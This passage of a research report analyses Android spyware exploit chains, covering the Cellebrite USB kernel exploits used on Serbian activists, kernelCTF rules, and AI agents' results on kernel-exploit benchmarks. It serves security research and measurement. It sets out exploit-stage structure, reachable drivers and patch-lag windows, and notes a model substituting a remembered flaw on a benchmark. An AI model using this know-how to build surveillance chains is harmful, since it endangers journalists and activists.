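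The main limit on an attacker who controls only system_server is that they can't freely choose which other processes to use. They have many rights, but SELinux confines them to those Android gave system_server, and they can use another process only as far as it accepts system_server's requests. An attacker who controls the kernel can change the code or data of nearly any process, unless a protection like Samsung's prevents it, and so can use whichever one has the right access. Predator needs this because the folders, the sound and the network connection belong to different processes.

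A kernel exploit also makes the vendor less dependent on the details of Android's services. If an update removed a right from system_server, spyware that relied on it would lose that function, but an attacker with kernel access could look for another process that still had the right. However, kernel exploits risk crashes and can need extra work for each phone model. They may not be worthwhile for an operator who mainly wants photos, or a few types of data that system_server can reach.

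More privileges don't automatically let spyware survive a restart. Android lets installed apps start again after a restart, so even a simple fake app can survive. An implant that exists only in the memory of other processes disappears, and Verified Boot stops an attacker with kernel access from permanently changing the system software to bring it back.

The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Finds Cellebrite Tool Used on Kenyan Activist's Phone* (2026) reports that a Predator infection on Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido's iPhone lasted less than a day, until he restarted the phone. Over the next six weeks the attackers sent him 11 more links, which all appear to have failed, probably because he didn't open them.

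On Android, even the version of Predator that survives a restart does not survive a factory reset, as Gentile and colleagues report.

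## What changes when the kernel is the point of entry?

In a remote chain, the attackers reach the kernel last, after taking over a browser process or an app. Someone holding the phone can start with the kernel, because it responds to whatever they plug into the USB port, even while the screen is locked. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces and intelligence agencies tools that use this to unlock phones and copy their data. The two best-documented uses of its kernel exploits took place in Serbia.

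### From a locked phone to root in four minutes

On 25 December 2024, seven men in plain clothes forced a 23-year-old student activist into a car in Belgrade and drove him to a police station. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist*, a briefing from February 2025, calls him "Vedran" to protect his identity. He switched off his Samsung Galaxy A32 and handed it over, and four men questioned him for six hours. Logs on the phone record what happened to it in the meantime:

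| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:36 | Vedran switches the phone off |
| 20:01 | Someone at the station switches it on, and does so again at 20:22 |
| 20:24 | An emulated USB device connects |
| 20:28 | The attackers' code runs as root |
| 20:37 | The screen unlocks, and a command then restarts the phone |
| 20:56 | Someone tries to install an app through Chrome, and Android asks for a fingerprint or PIN |
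| 21:13 | Code runs as root again |
| 21:31 | A Cellebrite tool called "falcon" arrives on the phone |
| 21:38 and 21:47 | The kernel reports errors |
| 21:50 | Code runs as root again, and file searches follow |

The attack had no browser or sandbox stage. A Cellebrite adapter apparently imitated a series of USB accessories whose kernel drivers contained flaws. The accessories all reported the same version number, 12.34, which real products from different makers would not do.

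The logs don't show how the attackers got from root to an unlocked screen. Vedran had switched the phone off, and kernel access alone would not have got them past the lock. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) explains that Cellebrite's tools can find the passcode on some phones by trying many possibilities. Finding the passcode this way would fit the nine-minute gap and explain how someone was using the phone again after the restart. But a person who knew the PIN could presumably have answered the prompt at 20:56, and the installation appears to have failed at that prompt.

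### Finding an exploit that fits

An operator with a locked phone may not know exactly which software it runs. According to Amnesty International, Cellebrite's adapter identifies the model and version, then downloads exploits that might work. For the best-protected phones, Cellebrite used to ask customers to send the device to one of its labs, which kept other people from obtaining its most valuable exploits. Downloading exploits only when a customer needs them is presumably a compromise between secrecy and convenience.

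The attackers do not seem to have known in advance which exploit would work on Vedran's phone. The logs show three attempts, each beginning when a USB hub connected and ending when it disconnected. An imitation webcam appeared only in the second attempt, and one of the imitation sound cards only in the third. Amnesty International concludes that the adapter tried several related exploits, and says the attackers may have needed to probe the kernel to find out which, if any, was compatible.

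Several of the accessories connected repeatedly over about 30 seconds, and an imitation mouse did so at least 42 times. Amnesty International thinks the attackers reconnected them to read kernel memory and arrange it as the exploit needed. The attackers' code was running as root about ten seconds after an imitation input device connected.

The last round of exploitation started differently, with the phone already unlocked and the operators copying falcon onto it through Android's debugging connection. The kernel then logged two errors, one in a memory-management feature and one while handling a USB input device. Amnesty International can't tell whether the exploit targeted the memory feature or only damaged kernel memory that the feature used. The operators had root access three minutes after the second error.

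### Three flaws in drivers for old accessories

Benoît Sevens of Google's Threat Analysis Group used Amnesty International's evidence to identify three flaws:

| Flaw | Driver | Class | What it gave the attackers | Android update with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-53104 | USB webcams | Out-of-bounds write | A way to corrupt kernel memory | February 2025 |
| CVE-2024-50302 | USB touchpads and similar devices | Information leak | Contents of kernel memory | March 2025 |
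| CVE-2024-53197 | USB sound cards | Out-of-bounds access | A way to corrupt kernel memory | April 2025 |

The accessories the adapter imitated made the flaws easier to find. Linux contains special code for individual products that don't follow the USB standard, and some of it runs for only one or two models. Once the researchers knew which webcam the adapter had imitated, they had to examine only a small piece of code, which had been in Linux since 2010. Because these drivers are part of Linux itself, the flaws could affect Android devices from any manufacturer, and Amnesty International estimates that the total could be more than a billion.

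Amnesty International has high confidence that the logs record a Cellebrite exploit chain, but describes the three flaws only as "likely" parts of that chain. The evidence is strongest for the sound-card flaw. While the imitation sound card was connected, the kernel's record of it changed from one model to another, which suggests that the attackers had overwritten that record. Nobody has worked out what the imitation mouse was for.

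Amnesty International had first seen traces of this exploit in mid-2024, in a case outside Serbia. It says Linux developers fixed the webcam and sound-card flaws that November. Both fixes were public when someone plugged in Vedran's phone a month later, but neither had appeared in an Android security bulletin. The attackers benefited from this delay, as Intellexa had with the epoll flaw.

The February 2025 update fixed only the webcam flaw. Google fixed the information leak in March (SecurityWeek, *Google Patches Pair of Exploited Vulnerabilities in Android*, 2025) and the sound-card flaw in April (SecurityWeek, *Android Update Patches Two Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2025). In both months, it warned that attackers might be using the flaws against a small number of targets.

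Amnesty International's briefing says that the February fix was enough to stop the whole chain from running code. This is hard to reconcile with its appendix, which says that the attackers used the webcam and the sound card in separate attempts and that either could have given them control. If the appendix is right, a phone with the February update may still have been vulnerable to the sound-card exploit until it received the April one.

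### Working back from crash logs

The earlier case began on 17 December 2023, when police stopped Ivan Bjelić, an environmental activist, on his way to Belgrade by bus. They gave him a written order to provide his PIN, so they did not need an exploit to unlock his Xiaomi phone. But the debugging connection that Cellebrite's tools use on an unlocked phone can't read the private data of apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. To read that data, the operators needed higher privileges, which falcon obtained through a flaw in the kernel.

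Amnesty International recovered falcon from the phone, along with Cellebrite logs confirming that it had read protected files. Amnesty did not recover the exploit, because falcon appears to load exploit code straight into memory without leaving a file. The remaining evidence of the exploit was a set of kernel crash logs.

Google received six of these logs, and Jenkins (2024) found useful information in four. All four pointed to a driver that passes multimedia work to a separate processor on Qualcomm's chips. However, the exploit had made many requests that the driver rejected immediately, for no obvious reason, so it was hard to tell which log messages were related to the flaw. Jenkins gave up trying to identify the flaw from the logs alone and reviewed the driver's code. In two and a half months, he and Horn found six flaws.

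Three of them were use-after-free flaws affecting the same type of kernel record, and the crashes suggested that the attackers had corrupted a record of this type. Jenkins ruled out one because using it should have produced log messages that weren't there, and another because it affected only kernels newer than the one on Bjelić's phone, leaving CVE-2024-43047 as the remaining candidate.

The logs also showed a date and time from the day of the search in a field that normally holds a number from 0 to about 6. Jenkins recognised it as the time a file was last changed, and inferred what kind of data the attackers had probably put in the freed memory. The timestamp is good evidence for how the exploit worked after the first memory error, but it doesn't distinguish between flaws that cause the same error.

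Jenkins writes that he cannot prove the attackers used CVE-2024-43047, although Google decided the evidence was good enough to list it as exploited. The main weakness is that he could only rule out flaws he had found, and a driver in which two people found six flaws within months could easily contain a seventh. He is much more confident that attackers were exploiting this driver, which the logs support directly.

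TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero day vulnerability under attack* reports that researchers told Qualcomm about the flaw on 29 July 2024 and that Qualcomm began notifying its customers on 2 September. The public bulletin followed in October, ten months after the attack on Bjelić's phone. Qualcomm did not fix two of the other flaws within the customary 90 days, and one was still unfixed after 145 days, when Jenkins published his analysis.

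Ordinary apps can get limited access to this driver on at least some phones. A spyware vendor might therefore have been able to use a flaw like this one at the end of a remote chain, though nobody has reported such a chain.

### The spyware came separately

Amnesty International found no spyware on Bjelić's phone, but it found spyware it named NoviSpy on the phones of other Serbian activists and a journalist. NoviSpy consists of two Android apps. Amnesty International attributes it with high confidence to the BIA, Serbia's security and intelligence agency, partly because one of the apps sent its data to an internet address belonging to the agency.

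NoviSpy doesn't need control of the kernel. One of its apps collects contacts, call logs and text messages and records through the microphone. The other misuses Android's accessibility features to take screenshots, and can also use the camera and track the phone's location. The screenshots could include Signal messages the owner was reading. An officer with the unlocked phone can grant the permissions these apps need, whereas a remote attacker would have to trick the owner into granting them.

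Officers sometimes needed Cellebrite to unlock a phone before they could install NoviSpy. In February 2024, police took the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after a traffic stop. His phone was off and he never gave them the passcode. Traces of a Cellebrite exploit appear at 11:31, the phone seems to have been unlocked by 11:53, and NoviSpy was running by 12:40. Amnesty International couldn't identify the flaw that the exploit used. It may have been in the bootloader, the software that starts the phone before the kernel runs, so the exploit may not have attacked the kernel. The phone of Nikola Ristić, a youth activist, was also infected with NoviSpy that November, after Cellebrite's tools were used on it.

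In another case, the BIA apparently did not need an exploit. An activist from the organisation Krokodil unlocked a phone in front of officers, in a room with several cameras, and then left it outside the interview room. Someone who seems to have known the unlock pattern connected the phone to a computer and installed both apps within about three minutes.

The app that someone tried to install on Vedran's phone fits this pattern, but the logs don't identify it.

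In response to the first report in December 2024, Cellebrite said that its products "do not install malware" or carry out real-time surveillance. Amnesty International's findings are consistent with this in a narrow sense. Amnesty found no Cellebrite feature for installing spyware, but an operator can install it by hand once the phone is unlocked. Cellebrite also said that it licenses its tools strictly for lawful use, with a warrant or consent, and that it would investigate.

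The attack on Vedran's phone came nine days after that report. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had found it appropriate to stop "the relevant customers" from using its products. Amnesty International could not find out how long the suspension would last, what conditions the customers would have to meet, or whether Cellebrite had considered Vedran's case. The BIA did not respond to Amnesty's findings.

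### How close is this to attacking a kernel alone?

The two Cellebrite attacks are the closest published cases to a standalone kernel task, a test that starts with ordinary code execution and ends when the kernel is compromised. On Bjelić's phone, falcon started from almost that position, since the operators could already run programs with limited rights. On Vedran's phone, the operators had no code running and had to attack the kernel through the cable.

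Both attacks required physical access to the phone. The exploit used on Vedran's phone also required a separate hardware product, an adapter that could imitate several accessories and switch between them quickly. The adapter relied on a stock of exploits for different phones and a way to choose among them.

Custody of the phone also let the operators restart it and try again when the exploit failed, while Bjelić sat in another room. Three of the four useful crash logs from his phone record a crash within 100 seconds of startup, so the exploit evidently failed several times before it worked. A remote attacker whose exploit crashed the phone that often would risk alerting the owner, and would have to get back in through the browser each time.

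Root access did not give the operators working spyware. On Vedran's phone they had root at 20:28, but half an hour later they were trying to install an app by hand and apparently failing. A restart at 20:37 had probably ended their root access, and Cellebrite's tool may never have let them use root for anything except unlocking the phone and copying data.

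## What does a standalone kernel task leave out?

The two attacks in Serbia did not go through the browser, and a standalone kernel task also leaves out most of the steps they did use, because the participant can already run ordinary programs on the machine and only has to take over its kernel.

Google's kernelCTF program, the best-known example of a standalone kernel task, pays outside researchers for working exploits against Linux kernels that Google selects. Google (2023) introduced the program to learn how well the latest stable kernel and Google's new protections withstand attack, not to imitate spyware. The program's differences from spyware matter when someone treats a kernelCTF exploit as evidence that its developer could build a full chain.

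### kernelCTF's rules

Participants connect over the internet to a machine that Google runs, where they start as an unprivileged user. The machine holds a "flag", a piece of secret text that they can read only after gaining root rights, and they send it to Google as proof. Google's rules offer three kinds of target:

| Target | Kernel | Features | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | Latest long-term Linux release, replaced every two to four weeks on average | io_uring off, nftables off from Linux 6.6 | No minimum, but a bonus at 90% |
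| Mitigation | An older release with Google's experimental protections, replaced far less often | Extra protection for kernel memory | At least 70% |
| COS | Two kernels from Google's cloud operating system, replaced every few weeks | io_uring and nftables on | No minimum |

Many exploitable flaws have been found in both io_uring, which programs use to queue file and network operations, and nftables, which filters network traffic. The rules also allow user namespaces, which give an ordinary user administrator rights inside an isolated part of the system. With those rights, the user can reach kernel code that would otherwise be inaccessible.

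One published version of the rules names Linux 6.1 as the current LTS kernel, so the kernels in use now must be newer, but the payment amounts still seem to apply. An LTS exploit earns $21,337, plus $10,000 for reliability, $20,000 for avoiding user namespaces and $20,000 for a zero-day. A COS exploit earns up to $21,000. The maximum total is $92,337, exactly what SecurityWeek reports that Nebula Security received for exploiting GhostLock, a Linux flaw from 2026.

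Although the rules don't name a processor type, participants are asked to describe how they gained control of "RIP", a register on the x86 processors used in most PCs and servers. Android phones use Arm processors.

Participants can download a copy of the exact kernel they will attack and use it for practice. If their exploit needs the kernel's randomized base address, they can ask Google for it, but they then lose the reliability bonus. The attackers in the Emirates had to get such addresses through information leaks.

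Participants choose the flaw, which can be one that Linux developers have already fixed, as long as the target kernel still contains it. A flaw counts as a zero-day only if it has no fix in the main Linux code and no public report. The epoll flaw in Predator's October 2021 chain was not a zero-day by that standard, because Linux developers had fixed it a year earlier. Each flaw earns a reward only once per target, so participants compete to be first.

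*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, turns kernelCTF entries into a narrower task. It reduces each exploit to a small program that only triggers the flaw, and the agent has to develop an attack from there. The agent works in a process with restricted rights inside a virtual machine. Becoming root inside a user namespace isn't enough to open the disk that holds the flag. Testers can turn address randomization and user namespaces on or off, so two results may come from quite different tasks.

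### Most Linux flaws are out of an app's reach

An unprivileged user on a server can use far more of the kernel than an Android app can. Shehada and Qian measured how much this matters. They started with 10,301 Linux kernel flaws that received CVE numbers between January 2024 and September 2026, and narrowed them down:

- 1,233 were in code that an ordinary app might be able to reach.
- 612 of those could corrupt or reveal kernel memory.
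- 152 of those appeared, from the source code, to affect a recent Android kernel and to be open to apps.
- 38 of those actually occurred when an AI agent tried to trigger them from an installed app.

The drop from 10,301 to 38 exaggerates the difference from kernelCTF. Many of the excluded flaws would presumably be useless there too, because they only cause a crash or affect features that Google's machines don't use. The last step, testing on a running Android system, is more informative. Three quarters of the flaws that still looked promising after a careful reading of the code failed this test. In over 60% of those failures the app lacked a permission, and in about 20% Android's kernel did not include the affected feature.

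User namespaces can make a standalone Linux kernel task less representative of an attack from an Android app. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF exploit for a flaw in Linux's packet sockets. Using the flaw requires a special networking privilege, which an ordinary Linux user can get through a user namespace. Ordinary Android apps can't use raw sockets, which require the same privilege, so Shehada and Qian's first filter removed flaws that need them. Calif's exploit was therefore valid in kernelCTF but probably wouldn't work from an Android app.

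A renderer can reach less of the kernel than an app can, and neither can reach some flaws, such as the one in the sound subsystem used in the Emirates chain. Leaving out these limits makes the task easier, because participants have more flaws to choose from without needing more skill. Google's bonus for avoiding user namespaces brings the task somewhat closer to attacking from an app.

### Phones have drivers that servers lack

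Shehada and Qian looked only at the standard kernel code that Google builds for all recent Android phones. Phone and chip makers add their own drivers to this code, which kernelCTF's server kernels don't need. Leaving out these drivers does not make the task easier, because a kernelCTF participant has to find an exploitable flaw in code that many more people have examined. Google Project Zero (2026) calls drivers a "soft target" on Android and notes that Google's threat analysts have reported 16 Android driver flaws exploited by attackers since 2023.

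The most thorough study of these drivers, *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), examined the software of 131 phones from seven makers to see which kernel drivers an ordinary app can use. Older chains, such as the one in the Emirates, often went through a privileged Android process to reach a vulnerable driver. Newer ones tend to attack the graphics driver directly with only an app's privileges, so they need one fewer exploit. According to Google's review of 2023, which the study cites, four of five full compromises of Android devices involved a graphics driver flaw.

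Maar and colleagues found 11 other drivers that apps could use on at least some phones, including drivers for signal processing, image decoding and AI. Results from a test app on 15 phones matched these findings. A phone's drivers depend mostly on its chips. Samsung's AI driver was present only on phones with Samsung chips. Apps could use Qualcomm's signal-processing driver on 83% of the Asus phones but only 48% of the Samsung ones. Cellebrite's tool appears to have attacked this Qualcomm driver on Ivan Bjelić's phone.

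The team then collected 50 known flaws in seven of these drivers and checked each phone's latest available software for 21 of them. They found that 59.1% of the phones still had at least one unpatched flaw that they rate as highly critical.

Maar and colleagues did not build any complete exploits, so the 59.1% is not the share of phones that someone could take over. They did trigger five of the flaws on a Galaxy S23, using driver versions from 13 phones. One of the five took more than 12 hours to trigger, which would make it a poor choice for spyware. They argue that phone makers should fix serious flaws without waiting for proof that someone can exploit them. That is sensible advice, but not requiring such proof makes the 59.1% hard to compare with a count of working exploits.

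The shorter route also has to start with an app's rights. Attackers who come through the browser still need a sandbox escape to get them, but they can then skip the step to the system user, as Negg's attackers did.

Google's own phones seem to expose fewer drivers to unprivileged apps. Jenkins found that such an app could use little besides the graphics driver on a Pixel 7, but could use several more drivers on two phones with MediaTek chips. One of these, an image-decoding driver, had two flaws. MediaTek had fixed one of the flaws in 2021, but only in some versions of the driver, so a fully updated Xiaomi phone still had a flaw that an Asus phone did not.

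The switch from x86 to Arm also mostly changes what a developer has to know, but it can matter more when a protection exists only on Arm. One such protection is memory tagging, which Pixel phones have supported since the Pixel 8. An exploit developed on an x86 server doesn't show whether its developer could bypass memory tagging. Spyware developers rarely have to for now, because it is off on these phones unless the owner turns on Advanced Protection mode.

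### How the work divided on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10

Spyware vendors don't publish how long their exploits take to write, so the best substitute for that data is two exploit chains that researchers wrote for Google's phones. Google Project Zero wrote the Pixel 9 chain after phone makers and other researchers questioned whether flaws in media decoders were exploitable. Some also doubted that any but the best-funded attackers could still break into an Android phone without the user clicking anything, or asked what an attacker could do with a compromised decoder.

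The chain needs two flaws. Google's Messages app automatically transcribes incoming audio, and a flaw in Dolby's audio decoder lets the attacker run code in the decoder's restricted process. That process can open a hardware driver called BigWave, and a flaw there leads to control of the kernel. The researchers estimated the time they spent on each:

| | Audio decoder | Kernel driver |
|---|---|---|
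| Preparation | About three weeks | About four weeks, to build a tool for analysing drivers |
| Finding the flaw | Less than two days | Less than one day |
| Writing the exploit | Eight person-weeks | Three weeks, for a basic version |
| Extra time if a missing protection had worked | At least one person-month | About six weeks |

The kernel exploit took a little over a quarter of the writing time. Its share rises to about two fifths when preparation is included. Both figures are rough because the team expects to reuse some of the preparation and the kernel exploit was basic.

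The Pixel 9's decoder ran without the system-call filter that Android's standard code applies to it, and kernel address randomization doesn't work on Pixel phones, a problem developers have known about since 2016. If both protections had worked, the decoder exploit would have taken at least 12 weeks and the kernel exploit about nine. The researchers say they might not have pursued the kernel flaw at all in that case.

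The kernel stage took little time on the Pixel 10. Google Project Zero (2026) reports that the decoder exploit needed mostly new addresses, plus a substitute for one function that was no longer available. The old kernel exploit did not work because it targeted the BigWave driver, which the Pixel 10 lacks. The researchers looked at a newer video driver by the same developers and, in two hours, found a missing size check that let a program read and change the kernel. They wrote a full exploit in less than a day.

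They call this flaw exceptional, so a day's work is not typical. They had also studied an earlier driver by the same developers, which presumably helped. But a vendor needs only the easiest flaw on the phone. The estimates from both phones suggest that the effort a kernel stage takes depends at least as much on the flaw the attacker finds as on the kernel's protections.

A test that supplies the flaw also leaves out the work of finding one and the risk of pursuing a dead end. The researchers found the three flaws in less than four days in total, but only after weeks of preparation, and they had examined other audio decoders with mixed results. Jenkins tried hard to exploit one of the two flaws in MediaTek's image-decoding driver, failed, and moved on to the other. Participants in kernelCTF take the same risk. *ExploitGym* removes it for an agent that receives a kernelCTF flaw, because someone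 has already exploited that flaw.

Neither Pixel chain is a commercial product, so the researchers didn't have to write an implant, run servers for customers or support other makers' phones. The decoder's process could also open a vulnerable driver directly, which spared them the extra steps that browser chains usually need. These figures therefore leave out some of the work a vendor would have to do outside the kernel stage.

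### Starting without a shell

On kernelCTF, participants can run a prepared program from a command line, in its own healthy process. In an exploit chain, the kernel exploit usually starts inside a process that the previous exploit has just taken over, with only that process's privileges and its memory in whatever state it was left.

Even moving an exploit from Android's debugging shell to an ordinary app can break it. Shehada and Qian's AI agent wrote a program for CVE-2026-43074 that gained root privileges when run from the shell. The program stopped working when the agent packaged it as an app, because the app had a different memory layout and different open files. An ordinary app is still an easier starting point than a hijacked renderer.

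A debugging shell sometimes has less access than an app. On the two MediaTek phones that Jenkins tested, apps could use the image-decoding driver but the shell could not, so someone who tested only from the shell would have missed both flaws. For most exploits the shell makes the task easier, but a result from a shell can overstate or understate what an app could exploit.

### When the exploit fails

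An LTS exploit can earn the basic kernelCTF reward even if it usually fails. For the bonus, Google runs the exploit repeatedly and counts how often it steals the flag. When an attempt crashes the kernel, the participant briefly loses a test machine.

A kernel crash on a target's phone can alert the owner, and the attackers must then restart the chain, where any stage can fail again. If a chain has three exploits that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only 73% of the time.

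Some stages can be less reliable than this. The Pixel 9 decoder exploit depends on guessing a value with 16 possibilities, so it fails 15 times out of 16. The decoder restarts about three seconds after a crash, so the attacker can resend the exploit until it works. A kernel exploit with the same success rate would restart the phone repeatedly. Tests that accept a single success therefore leave out the reliability that the kernel stage needs. Google's 70% and 90% thresholds require some of that reliability, although a vendor would probably want more than 90%.

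The task also ends once a participant has read the flag, so the machine can crash afterward without affecting the result. For CVE-2026-46242, Shehada and Qian's agent wrote an app that became root and turned off SELinux, but it damaged the kernel so badly that later system calls hung. The agent ran out of budget before the app could read the protected file. An implant that has to run for days could do little with such an exploit, even though it has technically taken over the kernel.

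After the kernel exploit works, spyware developers still have to put their code into the right processes and keep it hidden. On a Samsung phone, they may first have to get past the hypervisor's protections. The standalone kernel task leaves out all of this work, some of which requires the same knowledge of the kernel as the exploit.

### Other phones and later updates

A kernelCTF participant needs an exploit for one known build, while a vendor has to support many phones and identify each one before exploiting it, as Cellebrite's adapter did over USB.

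Moving an exploit to another build is often fairly easy. Shehada and Qian's agent adapted each of its 17 exploits to a newer build of the same Android kernel and to a neighbouring kernel version, and all 34 adaptations worked. On real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, 12 of 14 attempts succeeded. Both failures involved the same exploit, whose timing did not suit the Pixel 9. OtterSec's *OtterRoot* describes a Linux exploit that ran on different kernel builds without changes.

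Supporting more phones is mostly routine work, but a missing driver or a new kernel defence occasionally requires a new exploit, which nobody can plan for. The Pixel 10 needed a new kernel flaw, and the exploit for CVE-2021-0920 came in two versions that were almost separate exploits.

The task has no delivery stage because participants connect directly to the target. Getting an exploit onto a phone takes skills such as running websites and writing convincing messages, which an excellent kernel researcher may not have. Leaving delivery out narrows the task but does not make it a worse test of kernel exploitation.

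It is less clear whether a standalone kernel task leaves out the work of keeping a chain working. Google pays for an exploit once, and nobody has to repair it after a patch. But the LTS kernel changes often, which pushes participants towards the same routine a spyware vendor would need. OtterSec's researcher monitored the parts of Linux that often have exploitable flaws, partly to find out whether an attacker could keep root access by moving from one newly fixed flaw to the next. The exploit this produced worked for around two months, until the fix had spread.

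Android gives an attacker more time than that. Google took 71 days to patch the video driver flaw on the Pixel 10, the first time Android had fixed one of the reporting researcher's driver flaws within 90 days. The BigWave flaw on the Pixel 9 took more than six months to patch. Shehada and Qian found that at least one of their 17 flaws had been open at every point since the Pixel 9 went on sale in August 2024.

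A kernel specialist could therefore probably keep a supply of kernel exploits going, but a vendor also has to keep replacing the browser exploits.

### Where the task is harder than a vendor's job

Nearly all the complete Android chains that Google has recovered include a kernel exploit, so most vendors must either buy one or have someone who can write one. kernelCTF tests much the same skill. Google asks participants to explain how they triggered the flaw, leaked addresses, overwrote kernel memory and turned a weak form of access into a stronger one. Jenkins describes the same steps in the final stage of the Emirates chain.

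The vendors also had more time to exploit a flaw than kernelCTF participants do. Both the attackers in the Emirates and Predator's operators used flaws months after developers had fixed them, whereas fixes usually reach kernelCTF's LTS target within weeks.

Google's experimental protections can raise the difficulty further. Two of them make freed kernel memory harder to reuse, and Calif's exploit had to win two separate races to defeat them. Jenkins discusses one of them as something Linux might adopt in future, so the developers of the documented spyware chains had probably never faced it. Getting past such defences may well take more skill than any single step in those chains.

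A flaw from kernelCTF can also affect phones. GhostLock had been in Linux since 2011, and any logged-in user could exploit it. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw*, Nebula's exploit takes about five seconds and works 97% of the time. Shehada and Qian's agent, which had no access to Nebula's code, exploited the same flaw from an ordinary app on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. By then, a description of how to exploit GhostLock on Android was already public. It had appeared 62 days before Google shipped the fix for Pixel phones.

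## What does an AI system's success on kernel tasks show about building such chains?

Shehada and Qian's agent is one of several AI systems that wrote working kernel exploits in 2026. Most of the others attacked PCs or servers. They started with ordinary code execution and stopped once they controlled the kernel. Four published tests give enough detail about their conditions to be compared with a spyware vendor's work.

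### Four tests of kernel exploitation

Two of the tests are academic benchmarks. *ExploitGym* includes 193 Linux kernel tasks, some based on kernelCTF entries. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, which has 25 Linux and 20 Windows tasks.

AI companies ran the other two on their own models. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 21 recent Windows kernel patches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes attacks on a browser and on an operating-system kernel.

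| Test | What the AI system received | What counted as success | Attempts per task | Best kernel result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExploitGym* | Source code, a description of the flaw and a program that triggers it | Reading a secret that requires control of the kernel, using the supplied flaw | One, of up to two hours | GPT-5.5: 22 of 193, or 8 with protections on |
| KEX-bench (Jang and colleagues) | A description of the flaw, its patch and tools for studying the code; in half the runs, also an example program | One building block of an exploit, such as leaking a kernel address | One, with up to 200 or 300 tool calls | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 of 45, or 31 with the example program |
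| Windows patches (Xiao and colleagues) | Program files from before and after the patch and Microsoft's short advisory, but no source code | Full system rights, starting from a low-privilege account | Three | Claude Mythos Preview: 8 of 21 |
| Hardened kernel (OpenAI) | Source code and standard research tools, but no flaw | Higher privileges, starting from an unprivileged account | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra: one exploit, within 12 hours |

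The AI systems worked without expert guidance in all four tests. OpenAI's staff supervised its model for safety and checked the results, but the company's rules barred them from suggesting ideas. The model could use the web and run up to 64 helper agents.

*ExploitGym*'s main scores come from runs with the kernel protections off. When the testers repeated the solved tasks with the protections on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 22 to 8. Those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, fell from 12 to 3. The lower scores are more relevant to Android, where an ordinary app doesn't get the extra rights that user namespaces give on the test machines. However, one of the protections, kernel address randomization, doesn't work on Pixel phones.

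These scores probably understate what the models could do for an attacker. The testers counted an exploit only if it used the supplied flaw, but a spyware vendor would not mind which flaw it used. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers V8 and ordinary programs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 secrets but got credit for 120, because it used a different flaw for the other 90. Mythos Preview also solved more tasks when Anthropic extended the two-hour limit to six hours.

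Some of the tasks may be impossible. The benchmark's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That estimate covers the whole benchmark, so a precise success rate for exploitable kernel flaws can't be calculated from it and GPT-5.5's 22 successes.

Memory of published exploits could, on the other hand, inflate scores. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, after failing to exploit the flaw supplied in a V8 benchmark, recalled a different known flaw and used that. kernelCTF entries carry the same risk because they come with public explanations, although *ExploitGym*'s judges reject copies of known exploits. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of the problem by choosing flaws from after the models' training cutoff. Their eight full exploits, produced without source code, are therefore the best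 evidence among the three scored tests that a model can do new kernel work.

All these scores are also somewhat out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a revised *ExploitGym*, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 there. Both comparisons cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how much performance on kernel tasks improved.

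### Finding a flaw, triggering it and exploiting it

Success on a kernel task means different things in different tests. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an AI system that reproduces known flaws from 100 kernelCTF entries, which means triggering the error without exploiting it. KEX-bench requires the next step, a building block for an exploit, such as the ability to read or overwrite a chosen piece of kernel memory. The other three tests require full control.

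In these tests, Claude models produced the building blocks of a kernel exploit far more often than a complete one. With an example program to start from, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the required building block in 23 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks. In *ExploitGym*, which also supplied a program that triggered the flaw, the same model completed one of 193 kernel exploits, and none with protections on. The conditions differed, since KEX-bench provided the patch and a debugger, but Xiao and colleagues saw the same gap within a single test. In several Windows attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 obtained kernel read and write access and the addresses it needed, but it never combined them into a full exploit.

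In the Emirates chain, much of the work in the final stage likewise came after the first memory error. A benchmark that tests only a building block of an exploit doesn't measure that work, so even a very high score would be weak evidence that a model can build the kernel stage of a vendor's chain.

Epoch AI's review also distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI calls this a clear jump in exploit development.

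It was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered them up to $100 million in credits for the search. When the developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding flaws and exploiting them are also skills that don't always improve together. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than earlier models at identifying flaws but still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

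Epoch AI's index has no separate figure for kernels, and it includes tests on web applications and digital currencies. Its distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them is still useful here because vendors often use n-days, where the fix already reveals the flaw. Those vendors still have to exploit the flaw, which is the part of the job where AI has improved most. Vendors that want zero-days also need help finding flaws. In OpenAI's test three months later, a model found kernel flaws itself and exploited one of them.

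### Results on phones, and from browser to kernel

None of the four tests is known to have used a phone. *ExploitGym* doesn't cover Android, and OpenAI has withheld the names of its targets because some may still be vulnerable. Of the evaluations reviewed here, only Shehada and Qian's has Android kernel results. Most of the exploits they tried on real Pixel phones worked, so an Arm processor is not much of an obstacle in itself. However, their study did not include phone makers' own drivers or a browser stage.

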